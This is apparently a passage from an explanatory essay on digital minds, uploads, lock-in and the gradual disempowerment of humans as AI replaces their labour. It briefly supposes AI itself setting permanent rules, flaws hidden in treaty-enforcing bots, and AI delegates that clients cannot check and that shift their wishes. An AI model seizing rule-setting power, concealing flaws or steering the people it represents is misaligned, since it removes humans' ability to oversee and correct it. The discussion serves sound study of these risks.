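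Emma is a blend of thousands of people, so she is not a digitised human in the sense used here. An upload of one volunteer would have somewhat better protection, because the volunteer could agree to certain tests in advance and relatives could later ask what had happened. But an early, damaged copy might refuse tests that the volunteer had accepted. If the volunteer were still alive, a court would also have to decide whether the house belonged to the volunteer or the copy.

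Even uploads with full rights would be unusually easy to rob. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a hacker who replaces a population of digital minds can keep both the computers and their output, without the loss of production a country suffers when an invader massacres its human population.

### Rules that last

Karnofsky expects that digital people could make their societies extremely stable, which could lead to lock-in. They need not age or die, so a ruler might never need a successor. Whoever controlled the software of a virtual world could program it to block certain changes, or to reset the world and everyone in it to an earlier state if one occurred. Outsiders could still destroy the computers, but the computers might be light-years away from anyone who wanted to.

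Like Shulman's loyal copies, these methods could serve a dictatorship as well as a liberal constitution, so much would depend on who held power when the rules were set. If AI comes first, its owners or the AI itself might set the rules before the first upload exists. Digitised humans would then have only the rights and property those rules allowed.

Biological people have a special reason to want stable rules. Caplan's worry about expropriation by fast minds applies to wars and revolutions too. If a society ran a thousand times faster than normal and had one upheaval per century of its own time, there would be ten a year, or 800 in a human life of eighty years. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that a biological person would live through them all.

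They suggest that AIs they call treaty bots could enforce agreements permanently. If two sides that distrust each other build a treaty bot together, the more skilled side may be able to hide a flaw in it. It might be safer for the less skilled side to design the bot and the more skilled side to inspect it. In a treaty with superintelligent AI, biological people would be the less skilled side, and this method fails if they can't design a bot good enough for the job.

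Agreements would also have to hold across interstellar distances. Bostrom suggests giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey certain basic laws and to create only descendants who share that desire. A civilisation could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to do this. This requirement might count against sending uploads, because nobody fully understands the brain or knows how to install a permanent desire in one. Engineers cannot yet do this reliably with AI either, but they can at least choose how to train an AI.

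Permanent rules could also preserve mistakes. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many irreversible choices early, especially changes that might remove people's wish to reverse them. This advice is hard to reconcile with the permanent protection that biological people would need. Guaranteeing only a few things, such as safety and a minimum share of resources, would leave later generations freer than a complete constitution would.

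### How unaugmented humans could keep a say

Unaugmented humans might influence a world of faster minds as shareholders can influence a company without understanding its engineering. Shulman and Bostrom compare these humans to minorities that societies already protect at some expense, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold this protection, which would make it more secure.

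Shulman and Bostrom recognise that it may be wrong to design someone's loyalties in advance. Many people would object if parents did this to a child through genetic engineering. They reply that parents can leave a child's character to nature, while programmers have to give an AI some preferences and might as well choose good ones. This defence does not extend to uploads, who already have their own preferences. Biological people might therefore find it easier to create AI that protects them than to persuade fast and numerous uploads to do so.

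People could also use AI to act for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists AI delegates among possible remedies for the loss of human influence. A delegate would represent a person faithfully while keeping up with other AI. For example, it might read a proposed law, work out how the law would affect that person, and negotiate changes with other people's delegates, all overnight.

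A delegate could make up for its client's slowness, but even a brilliant one would have no bargaining power if nobody needed the client's labour, money or vote. The client would also have trouble checking the delegate's work, and might gradually come to want whatever the delegate recommended. Companies could probably afford better delegates than most people could.

### Losing influence gradually

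Kulveit and colleagues doubt that property and votes would protect people for long. Their main premise is that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, people could still vote and buy things, but they could no longer halt the system.

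Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what might follow. A government that does not need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. If most tax revenue came from AI companies and AI staffed the police, every government could be in that position.

Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions may survive sudden wealth if they are already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, so its experience is only a partial test.

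People might lose influence while growing richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can produce and share more work than ever, although their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI had outbid them for land and energy. If someone's income rose fivefold while land and energy prices rose twentyfold, they could afford only a quarter as much of both.

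Capital might not protect its owners. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Welfare payments have a different weakness, because people would come to depend on a state that no longer needed them. Uploads would face the same problems as biological people once AI could do their work more cheaply.

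All of this could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. A firm that insisted that humans make its decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that restricted AI would fall behind others. Shulman and Bostrom's protective majority of digital minds might help, because those minds would care about people's rights for their own sake. But AI companies would have to build them, and most customers would rather buy an AI that puts the customer first.

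*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people would probably lose their jobs well before their votes, and a majority of angry voters could tax AI heavily or stop its spread. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, and much less effective unless many countries adopt them.

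Voters would also have to notice what was happening, which might be difficult in a booming economy. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. People could then see their influence shrinking while they still had enough to respond.
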